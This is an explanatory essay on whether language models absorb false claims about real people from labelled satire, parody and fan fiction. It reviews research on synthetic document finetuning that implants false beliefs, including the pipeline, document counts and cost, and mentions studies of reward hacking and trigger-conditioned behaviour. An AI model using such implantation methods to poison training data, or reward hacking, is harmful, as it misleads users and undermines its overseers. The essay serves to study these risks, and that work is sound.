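# Do Language Models Learn That a Text Is Fiction, or Absorb Its Claims About Real People?

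## What is the difference between learning a label and absorbing a claim?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and chatbots like ChatGPT are built on one or more of them. Developers train a model on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. Some of that writing makes claims about real people that its writers never meant as fact. It includes satirical news, posts from parody accounts, and real person fiction, which is fan fiction about living or historical people. Such texts usually carry a label, which is any sign, in the text or around it, that readers should not take the text's claims as true. Examples are the word "satire" at the top of a page and the words "parody account" in a profile.

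A person who reads the label and the claim together will normally remember them together, but a model trained on both may not. If the model retains the claim without the label, it has absorbed a false statement about a real person.

### How a model learns from text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, its weight, and training consists of adjusting the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Software cuts each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes a little more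 probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training tries to make this sum small:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each term is the model's probability for one token, given all the tokens before it. Finetuning, one of the stages after pretraining, trains the model further on a smaller and more specific set of texts. It takes far less compute than pretraining, so researchers usually use it for experiments.

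The pretraining loss has no term for truth. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in pretraining data carry no "true" or "false" labels, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. A word like "satire" at the top of an article is more text for the model to predict, not a truth label. When the article goes on to make its invented claim, the loss rewards the model for assigning that claim a high probability *after the word "satire"*. The loss on that article does not measure how probable the claim becomes when somebody asks a plain question without such a word, which is what matters to the person in the article.

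The model's answer therefore depends heavily on what is in the prompt, the text that the model receives. If a user pastes the satirical article into a chat and asks about it, the prompt contains both the label and the claim. In-context learning means using information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Out-of-context learning means using information that appeared only in training. The term "out-of-context learning" goes back to Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

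Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives an example of how models can use such information. A model asked who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and told to answer at once, can reply "Camilo José Cela". It has presumably combined two facts from its training, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, without writing either down.

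*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) finetuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One description stated that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The models were then asked how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather, with no mention of Pangolin or German. They failed when the finetuning texts repeated each description in the same words. When each description was rewritten in 300 different ways, they often behaved correctly if the prompt named the chatbot, and sometimes if it named only the company. The models were GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, which are much weaker than current models, and larger models did better. The effect of varied wording may still matter for jokes about public figures, since a popular one circulates in hundreds of versions.

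Out-of-context learning doesn't inherently favor sound conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) finetuned five well-known models on new facts and traced both their correct and false inferences to the same ability. The models deduce implications by associating two concepts, whether or not the two are causally linked.

### Three texts about an invented person

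Suppose Tamsin Orrevik, an invented person, is deputy mayor of Port Ennick, an invented harbour town. The town owns a lighthouse and has never sold it, and Orrevik has never suggested doing so. Three texts about her are in a model's training data.

- A satirical news item, under the heading "Satire": "Deputy mayor Tamsin Orrevik said on Tuesday that she had sold the Port Ennick lighthouse to pay a parking fine."
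- A piece of fan fiction, with the note "real people, invented events": "Tamsin put down her cup. 'I sold the lighthouse,' she said. 'It was that or the car.'"
- A post from an account named "Tamsin Orrevik (parody)": "Yes, I sold the lighthouse. Ships have phones now."

The post is a labelled impersonation, text in a real person's voice with a mark that it is an imitation.

The labels work like an operator that Lewis (1978) described in *Truth in fiction*. He proposed treating much talk about stories as if it began with "in such-and-such fiction…", which a speaker may pronounce or leave unspoken. "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" is false as a report about London's past residents, but it becomes true when "In the Holmes stories" is added to the front. With the operator in place, "in this story, she said X" does not imply "she said X".

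Speakers often leave the operator out, so a plain question can be ambiguous. *Telling the Tale* (2020) gives the example of asking whether Holmes lived on Baker Street. In a quiz, the correct answer is "true", but a naive tourist who asks the same thing near the Underground station should be told "no". The difference matters little for Holmes but a great deal for Orrevik, because her name refers to a real person whether or not the text is a story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* makes the same observation about Napoleon, who does not become a fictional entity by appearing in a novel. Without the operator, the sentence about Orrevik becomes an accusation against her.

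Lewis also proposed that a prefixed sentence is true when the claim after the prefix holds in certain possible worlds. In these worlds someone tells the story as known fact, and everything else differs as little as possible from our world (or, in a second version, from what the author's community believed). This explains why Holmes has a liver though no story mentions it, since the fiction keeps everything from reality that it does not change. In these terms, a model that takes the lighthouse story at face value mistakes the actual world for one where the story is told as known fact.

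The same account shows why disbelieving everything under a label would be a mistake, since the satirical item in this example also contains true statements, namely that Orrevik is deputy mayor and that Port Ennick has a lighthouse. The style of the writing can't replace the label either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reports that every proposed stylistic mark of fiction can also be found in non-fiction that imitates it. It also counts a newspaper piece full of irony as non-fiction, so the operator "in this story" fits satire only loosely, and "according to this joke" might be a better prefix.

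The impersonation is the hardest of the three to handle because it lacks even the words "she said". García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* quotes Lewis on Conan Doyle, who pretended to be a doctor named Watson publishing truthful memoirs. The person running the parody account does much the same, but pretends to be a real person with a real job. Only one word in the account name shows that the post isn't a real confession.

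All three texts also contain two claims: that Orrevik sold the lighthouse, and that she said so. A model could reject the first as absurd but absorb the second, and it would still attribute a false quotation to her.

### Four possible results of training

A model trained on these texts may learn both the claim and the label, only one of them, or neither. Absorption is the failure in which the model comes to treat the claim as true, whatever the label said. Asking the model two questions in a new conversation, with web search off, helps to distinguish these outcomes.

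| What the model learned | "Did Tamsin Orrevik really sell the Port Ennick lighthouse?" | "What have satirists and fan writers made up about her?" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and label | No, that comes from satire and fan fiction | That she sold the lighthouse |
| Claim alone | Yes, to pay a parking fine | Nothing relevant |
| Label alone | No sign of it, though people do write satire about her | That such pieces exist, with no details |
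| Neither | Does not know, or guesses | Does not know, or guesses |

The word "really" in the first question rules out the quiz reading. Even so, a "yes" is more informative than a bare "no", which fits three of the four rows, because a model that never learned anything about Orrevik may still rate it unlikely that a deputy mayor sold a lighthouse. Only the second question shows whether the label had any effect.

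Real models will not fit neatly into these rows. They choose words partly at random, so a result is a rate, such as three "yes" answers in ten tries. A model may also answer the second question correctly and the first incorrectly. Its weights then contain both the label and the claim, but the label does not keep the model from stating the claim as fact, and Orrevik is no better off than if the model had never learned the label.

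### Three routes to the same false answer

Suppose now that a chatbot tells a stranger that Orrevik sold the lighthouse. Absorption is one explanation.

Another is confabulation, in which the model produces a false claim that appears in no training text or fetched page. If the model has learned that Orrevik is a local politician and a user asks about a scandal, the most likely next words describe one. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong answers when asked for the title of OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The research paper behind OpenAI's post, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, shows that the training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

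The remaining explanation is a retrieval error, which occurs outside the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other parts. A system with web access can fetch pages and write its answer from them, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that this technique does not change the weights. A retrieval error occurs when the system misreads, merges or wrongly trusts those pages. It might fetch the satirical item without its heading, or confuse Orrevik with a namesake who did sell a lighthouse.

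The stranger sees the same sentence each time. Telling the routes apart takes further tests, and the best developed of them looks for inconsistency. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their method draws several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the groups:

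H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers out of ten have Orrevik selling the lighthouse over a parking fine, H is 0. If the ten split evenly over five different scandals, H is log 5, about 1.6, and the model is probably making things up. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks the method scored 0.79 at picking out wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is uninformative and 1 is perfect; a version that ignored meaning and compared wordings scored 0.69. The researchers also tried it on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 real people, all with a Wikipedia page but without much else about them online. There it beat simply asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

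The method is of little help with absorbed claims. Farquhar and colleagues say it does not cover models that are consistently wrong because of erroneous training data. A model repeats an absorbed falsehood as consistently as a well-known fact. A weakly absorbed claim, though, might surface in only some of the answers, and the test can then mistake it for a confabulation. Switching off web search would expose many retrieval errors, and searching the training data for the lighthouse story would help to separate absorption from confabulation. Outsiders can seldom do this search; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent. This makes real incidents harder to investigate, because the injured person usually has only the model's answer.

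### What "belief" means for a model

Saying that a model believes a claim is shorthand for saying that it answers and reasons as if the claim were true, whether or not it has any inner experience. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use "internalize" in nearly this sense. In their example, a model has internalized the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to the extent that it suggests travelling to Rome when asked how to get to the tower.

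Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set a similar standard and tested how deep such a belief goes. A model that believed a claim would apply it in relevant tasks as well as repeat it when asked directly. For example, they implanted the false claim that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and asked the model to write code for a smart oven. For Orrevik, an equivalent test would ask for a short biography to print in a conference programme, or ask who pays for repairs to the lighthouse. If the biography mentions the sale, or the model answers that a private owner pays, it is applying the claim beyond the sentence that stated it.

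Repetition alone is much weaker evidence that a model has absorbed a claim. A model can complete "Tamsin Orrevik sold the…" with "lighthouse" because it has memorised a string of words, just as many people can finish a nursery rhyme without believing what it says. It can also repeat the sentence because the prompt reads like the opening of a joke, and the continuation is correct for that joke.

Belief in this sense can also vary from task to task. Slocum and colleagues finetuned one model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it. Similarly, a model might call the lighthouse story satire when someone asks it to check the article, but include the sale as fact when someone asks for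 Orrevik's biography.

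## Does a warning on the training text stop a model believing it?

Researchers can test a label directly by training a model on false documents that carry a clear warning and then asking it about the claim. Slocum and colleagues did this in an appendix to the study that implanted the cake and gravity claims. They were studying whether false documents would still change a future model that could recognise them as fake, rather than how models treat satire, so they made some of the documents extremely easy to recognise. The warnings weakened belief in claims that were already hard to believe, but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. Interpreting this result requires knowing what the same documents do without a warning.

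### How to implant a false claim

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which means training a model further on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Safety researchers use SDF to see how a model behaves when it holds a particular false belief, for example about its own situation.

1. They wrote an account, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences. The detail settles awkward questions in advance, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the year.
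2. A language model turned the account into documents. It listed kinds of document (news articles, academic papers, textbooks), thought up ideas for each kind, wrote the texts at about 500 tokens apiece, and then criticised and revised them.
3. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They also put a short tag before each synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss. Without these two measures, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
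4. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on the mixture, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. Each model normally received one false claim.

The documents for the claim that Tamsin Orrevik sold the Port Ennick lighthouse might include a council report on the sale, an interview with the buyer and a sailing guide that names the new owner. Generating a full set cost about $80.

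When the researchers improved a set of poor documents in different ways, the model's belief in the false account rose if the documents agreed with the account and restated it clearly. Making the documents look more real mattered much less. Training on paraphrases of the account was enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the model used the claim in other tasks much more often when the claim had appeared in many kinds of training document.

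### Twenty-four claims

A model's training data contains a great deal about gravity and very little about the Estonian government, so falsehoods about the Estonian government should be easier to implant. The researchers sorted their claims into four groups by how much the model's existing knowledge contradicts them. Two of the groups depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

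| Group | What contradicts the claim | Claims used in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious (9) | Basic knowledge of the world | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law; 2 + 2 gives different results in different places; programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that reviewers skip; honeybees can fly faster than 80 mph; Western intelligence faked the Berlin Wall; lightning forms exact circles and triangles; New Zealand has a third main island; the Great Wall of China continues under the Pacific |
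| Subtle (5) | Specialist knowledge | Bedrock would rise 15 metres a year after the Antarctic ice sheet collapsed; small children dream only in black and white; Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane; all large neural networks converge on equivalent solutions; traders unconsciously prefer prices at Fibonacci ratios |
| Before the cutoff (5) | Some news coverage in the training data | Estonia's coalition collapsed in June 2022 over military aid to Ukraine; a US drug advisory panel unanimously backed the ALS drug Relyvrio; the Jedek language died out in 2022; Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022; the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected an offer from LIV Golf |
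| After the cutoff (5) | Nothing | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed; the US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days; three further items concern an attack on Minnesota lawmakers, the detention of Istanbul's mayor and a new quantum theory of gravity |

The Johnson claim is the closest of these to a false story about a public figure. Johnson joined LIV Golf, a breakaway league, but in the false documents he turned down $200 million out of loyalty to the established tour.

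The last group is weaker evidence of what the training did than the other three. Slocum and colleagues built it from surprising real events, and the false version was typically that the event had not happened. For at least two items, the Minnesota attack and the mayor's detention, their published list seems to describe the real event instead. The false versions were also plausible, and the model often leaned towards them before any training.

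### How deep the beliefs went

The study measured "belief depth" by generality, robustness and internal representation. It compared SDF with a persuasive system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) and with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to overwrite a single fact.

Generality is whether a model uses a claim in other tasks, such as the smart-oven task. The researchers also asked about the claim's consequences and requested Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one. SDF models often used the implanted claims, though less reliably in the egregious group. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the model with the Fibonacci claim recommended it and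 cited the fictitious researcher from its training documents. The beliefs also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the documents were all in English. System prompts also did well on generality, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

SDF models held on to false claims more firmly than prompted models did. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense. The Kansas model still replied that the amendment had passed, "according to verified information", although voters had rejected it. In another test, Claude argued against the claim over four turns. SDF models usually held their position and argued back, while prompted models often gave way. More reasoning did not help much either. When Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed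 sides partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

Belief in the false claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed true account. But the original model, which had not been trained on the claim, shifted toward it to a similar degree when the search returned the *false* account. The drop therefore reflects how readily these models accept search results, which means a false page could also mislead a chatbot that looks it up.

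The researchers used linear probes to test how the model represented the claims internally. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell true sentences from false ones using the numbers inside a model as it processes them. Probes trained on general knowledge classified most SDF claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell the two apart. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all the after-cutoff ones and three of the five before-cutoff ones. Catching a claim doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved it, because the probe may have picked up on a quirk of the documents, such as words expressing surprise, which were much more common in them than in ordinary web text.

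Slocum and colleagues conclude that SDF "often (but not always)" implants genuine beliefs. That seems fair, but on several tests the judge discarded ambiguous answers, so the belief rates on those tests cover only unambiguous answers. On open-ended questions about events after the original model's training cutoff, the finetuned models declined to answer about 20 percent of the time and the original model about 50 percent.

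### How much text it takes, and for which claims

The researchers also trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, belief in the subtle and before-cutoff claims was already strong on simple questions, while belief in the egregious claims kept increasing with more documents.

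Repeating documents could partly replace using more distinct ones. With the total amount of training held fixed, belief in the more plausible claims was just as high with far fewer distinct documents, each seen several times. But belief in an egregious claim, the "ignore below" comment, fell from 80 to 50 percent when the researchers used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000.

To predict which claims would take hold, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions before any false training. Each question had one true and one false option, and they recorded the probability the model assigned to the false one. This predicted the later strength of the belief fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, so it accounted for around three-fifths of the variation between claims. Asking the model to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well. Twenty-four claims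 are not many to fit a curve to, but the trend is clear enough that training more easily implants falsehoods to which the model already assigns a higher probability.

### Adding the warnings

The simplest warning was a sentence at the top of every document describing it as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue.

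Both warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the subtle, before-cutoff and after-cutoff claims. For example, the longer warning on an article about Dustin Johnson made clear which sentence to disregard, but a model trained on thousands of such articles still learned to answer as if he had turned down LIV Golf.

Slocum and colleagues also tried warnings that were harder to overlook, including a line announcing "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and found the same pattern. Because a chat model might treat conversations more critically than documents, they also trained on invented exchanges between a user and an assistant, with the warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The warning worked slightly better in the user's message, but again only for egregious claims. The only intervention that prevented belief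 in every group was an instruction, in chats, to *pretend* that the claim was true, which labels the claim and also gives the model a role to play.

When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the disclaimer and recognised them as false. It did so through in-context learning, but in the belief tests the researchers asked about the claim without showing the warning. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either does not apply its critical ability during training or recognises the falsehood and absorbs the claim anyway. Their tests do not distinguish between these explanations, or show whether the finetuned model could still report from memory that its information came from documents marked as fake. Asking the second question about Orrevik ("What have satirists and fan writers made up about her?") would reveal this.

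A model's suspicion of a text seems to play a small part in this kind of training. The original Llama model rated many of the unmarked documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as much so as the ones with a warning, yet training on them still changed its beliefs. After training, a model rated the documents about the claim it had been taught as more realistic than before, in some cases more realistic than ordinary web text. The researchers also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining SDF before giving it the false documents, but this did not protect it from believing them. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents appeared had no strong effect either.

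### Why a plausible accusation is the hard case

False statements damage a reputation most when they are easy to believe. Hardly anyone would think less of Orrevik after reading that she faked the Berlin Wall, but many would after reading that she had taken money from a property developer. Harmful falsehoods about people therefore tend to be plausible, and the warnings did little or nothing to stop models believing plausible claims.

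Satire mixes absurd claims with believable ones. Orrevik's sale of the lighthouse is absurd, and a label might help a model reject it, but the unpaid parking fine behind it is believable. If the pattern in these experiments holds for satire, a model could correctly treat the sale as a joke and still believe that the deputy mayor does not pay her fines.

A model is more likely to believe a false claim about an obscure subject, because there is less true text to compete with it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained small Qwen models on mixtures of true and false statements about the same well-established facts. When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half were false, and to more than 55 percent when nine-tenths or more were false. A famous golfer's move to a new league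 generates plenty of accurate reporting, but a joke about Orrevik's parking fines may be the only text about them, because nobody publishes articles saying she has paid them.

None of the plainly false claims in Slocum and colleagues' set accuses a named living person of wrongdoing, and a chat model may be more reluctant to repeat an accusation than to misreport a golfer's career. The nearest evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which used real social media posts about a group of people. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them,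 or neutral text, and then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

After training on the misleading posts, 15 of 36 answers presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after the corrected posts. Thirteen of those 15 answers came from prompts that did not mention arson. The answers often omitted the number 183 but still described the arrests. The misleading posts led to between 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 in each training run, so the exact rate is unreliable, but neither comparison group exceeded 1 in 12 in any run.

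The experiment also used very little text by the standards of SDF. Its main version used 100 passages, which made up about 4,500 of 256,000 tokens, or less than 2 percent. The posts carried no warning, so the experiment did not test the effect of labels. But its results suggest that replacing a false statement with the true one works much better than the warnings did in Slocum and colleagues' tests, though the two studies used different models and claims.

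### Repetitions and contrary results

Other researchers have since used SDF on different models and found the same basic effect, but they did not repeat or vary the warnings. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 versions of Qwen3-8B on one false claim each, with 10,000 documents per claim. They looked for words like "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal activity while it processed a false statement. These words appeared for false claims in general, but not for the claim a model had been trained on. They too report that most egregious claims are hard to implant.

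They also found that training on a single false claim made models worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, although general test scores stayed the same. They measured this by how much more probability each model put on "real" for the names of real things than for those of fictional ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small study of Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, found something similar with probes. In the larger model, the gap between the average probe scores of plainly true and plainly false statements shrank from 0.88 to about 0.73. Training on mathematics problems narrowed it almost as much, to 0.75, so part of the loss may come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

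The same small study reports that SDF shifts a model's belief more for statements it considers very unlikely than for statements it is unsure about. This is compatible with the finding about plausibility, because a large shift can still end short of belief. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47 on the probe's scale, which leaves the model undecided. A claim about a newly discovered dwarf planet rose only from 0.85 to 0.94 but ended near certainty. For a person harmed by a false claim, the model's final level of belief matters more than the size of the shift.

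Studies disagree more about whether models apply an implanted claim beyond direct questions. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety, used about 9,600 longer documents (20.5 million tokens) to implant claims in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that the models could recall a claim when asked but often failed to act on it in other tasks. To get around this, the researchers dropped the tag that Slocum and colleagues had used to keep the claim out of unrelated conversations, and sometimes the ordinary web text as well. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports a similar result for documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, which changed the sentiment of answers to direct questions but not what the models did in practical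 tasks.

Tian and Rizoiu measured this gap with a guessing game. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per false fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". On direct questions, the models preferred the false capital 96 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, a fixed rule picked a capital based on the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, and the false capital won only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. Short, repetitive statements about famous capitals are a poor way to implant a usable belief, as the results on document variety would predict. Even so, the game is a reason not to infer much from a single wrong answer. Some models also showed the reverse problem, still preferring the right capital on a direct question but making more wrong choices in the game.

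The most serious challenge is to the belief tests. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking is acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and models that learn to do it can start to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model in its prompt that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this spread, so a sincere belief that it was acceptable should have prevented it too. The SDF model passed belief tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including the adversarial ones, but after it learned to reward hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had read no such documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model.

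Jose and Stastny argue that SDF is good at creating new associations but unreliable at overriding established ones. If so, their result is less reassuring for Orrevik than it sounds, because an unfounded story about a little-known person has no established association to override. And someone who asks a chatbot for her biography gets the model's stated answer, even if the model's belief in it is shallow.

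### From these warnings to real labels

A model may handle a warning differently when it meets the text in the ordinary course of pretraining. All of these models had finished pretraining before they met the false documents. In Slocum and colleagues' setup, documents on one claim then made up about half of what the model read at the very end of its training, whereas a satirical article in a pretraining set is one text among billions. Such concentrated training leaves recognisable traces in a model's activations, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which included models trained on five of the same false claims, among them the one about Kansas. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that, without precautions, traces of the implanted subject showed up even while a model was processing unrelated web pages.

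The training data also repeats each false claim far more often than would ever happen for most people. A widely shared joke about a president might appear in thousands of copies and variants, but a joke about a deputy mayor will not. The bushfire experiment shows that 100 passages can be enough in finetuning, but it is unclear how that number translates to pretraining, where the passages would be scattered among trillions of tokens.

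Finally, the experiment attached its warnings to sober documents, written and revised to make the claim convincing, rather than to satire or fan fiction. The text therefore contradicted the warning. Satire usually exaggerates throughout, and fan fiction has scenes and dialogue that a news report lacks. A model could use those cues to keep the claims apart from fact even if it ignored the heading, which would make labels on real satire and fan fiction more effective than these warnings. On the other hand, the longer warning in the experiment identified the false statements one by one, while the word "satire" at the top of an article doesn't show which parts are false.

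## Why might a model learn the claim and lose the label?

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained could spot the warnings when asked, but still absorbed the plausible claims. A simple explanation is that the training loss did not require the models to keep the claim and the warning together.

### What the loss leaves open

Take the satirical news item in which Tamsin Orrevik sells the Port Ennick lighthouse. At the point where the item names what she sold, training adds a term to the loss:

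−log p("lighthouse" | "Satire: Deputy mayor Tamsin Orrevik said … she had sold the Port Ennick")

Many different changes to the weights would raise this probability. One makes the model predict the sale only after the word "satire", and another makes it predict the sale wherever Orrevik and the lighthouse come up. Both can lower the loss on this item by the same amount, and nothing in the item would penalise the more general change.

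Any penalty has to come from other, unlabeled training texts where the claim would be out of place, such as a council report that lists the lighthouse as town property. A model that expects the sale everywhere will predict that report badly, so training on it weakens the expectation. There may be no such text about Orrevik, and the billions of pages that never mention her or her lighthouse have almost no effect on what the model predicts about either.

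### A toy model

A toy model with two adjustable numbers can illustrate how training might divide the change between them. Its percentages are not estimates for any real system. The model uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where 0 means a probability of 50 percent, +4 about 98 percent and −4 about 2 percent.

log-odds of the claim after the label = w + v

log-odds of the claim without the label = w

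Here w is the model's general expectation of the claim, and v is how much the label changes that expectation. Before training, w = −4 and v = 0, so the model gives the claim a probability of about 2 percent with or without the label.

Now train it on labelled satire alone. The loss is −log σ(w + v), where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Its slope is the same for both numbers:

∂loss/∂w = ∂loss/∂v = −(1 − σ(w + v))

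Each training step therefore raises w and v equally. Raising the labelled log-odds from −4 to +4 takes a total increase of 8, so w and v each rise by 4. The model now gives the joke a high probability after the label, as it should, but w has risen to 0, so the probability without the label has gone from about 2 percent to 50 percent.

Adding unlabelled true documents changes this, because they push w down whenever it rises. If they hold w at −4, the whole rise of 8 has to come from v.

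| Training | w | v | Claim after the label | Claim without the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Labelled satire only | 0 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| Labelled satire and enough unlabelled true documents | −4 | 8 | 98% | 2% |

It can take many true documents to offset the satirical ones. The model already predicts the true documents well at the start, so each one pushes w down with a force, σ(w), of only 0.018, while a satirical item pushes it up with a force of 0.982. Keeping w still would at first take about 55 true documents for every satirical one. With one true document per satirical item, belief without the label climbs to about 17 percent before it falls back.

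The starting value of w also matters. After training on labelled satire alone, w ends halfway between where it began and +4. An absurd claim that starts at −8 ends at −2, or 12 percent, while a plausible one that starts at −1 ends at +1.5, or 82 percent. This matches the effect of Slocum and colleagues' warnings, which helped mainly with absurd claims. The match only weakly supports the toy model, because it is easy to fit two numbers to a known result.

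### Does real training move a shared term?

Some finetuning does seem to work largely by changing something like w. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) finetuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on tasks that require out-of-context learning. In one task, the model learned to pick risky options and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it learned the distances from a city with a code name to other cities and had to identify the city. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and recorded what it added to the model's internal numbers. The additions pointed in almost the same direction at every position, both in a training example and in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Replacing the adapter with a single fixed vector worked as well or better on these tasks, although for the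 city task they added the vector only at the code name.

The effect of a shared change can still depend on context. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks when a trigger phrase appeared and to play safe otherwise. Training a fixed vector, always added at the last position of the prompt, produced this behavior almost perfectly. They suggest that the vector changes which earlier words the last position draws on, so the model takes risks only when the trigger is there. The training set contained examples with and without the trigger, the contrast needed to separate v from w in the toy model. However, the model did badly when asked to report that it had such a trigger.

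In the toy model, w changes only because the label leaves the claim improbable at first. If v started at 8, the labelled log-odds would start at +4 and training would change almost nothing. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case by finetuning GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned to do both. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, but often still in capitals.

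The instruction had to describe the habit. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave more generally. Prompts about malice or subtle errors in code reduced this effect, but a meaningless string and a similar-looking prompt that left out the errors did not. The researchers also taught a smaller model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the explicit instruction. Tan and colleagues conclude that a prompt that makes the training text less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour generally. Other prompts could still bring out the suppressed behaviour.

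The word "satire" makes a joke more likely without making this particular joke likely, so a model that has never read about Orrevik's lighthouse still has to learn of the sale from the item itself. The model can probably already imitate mock news, so the label should limit changes to its general style more than changes to its output about Orrevik.

The loss account also fits the one intervention that prevented belief in all of Slocum and colleagues' claims, which was to instruct the model in chats to pretend. That prompt contained the false story and told the model to affirm it, so the training answers were already likely. Slocum and colleagues instead suggest that the update changes the role the model is playing rather than its beliefs. Their longer warning fits the loss account less well. It also summarised the false story, which should have made the document easier to predict, yet the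 model still came to believe plausible claims.

### How models represent truth and "not"

Learning to tell true text from false can itself reduce a model's loss. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that false statements tend to occur together, so recognising one helps a model predict the next. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked about 2.1 percent of the events mentioned as certainly not having happened. Two mentions from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict.

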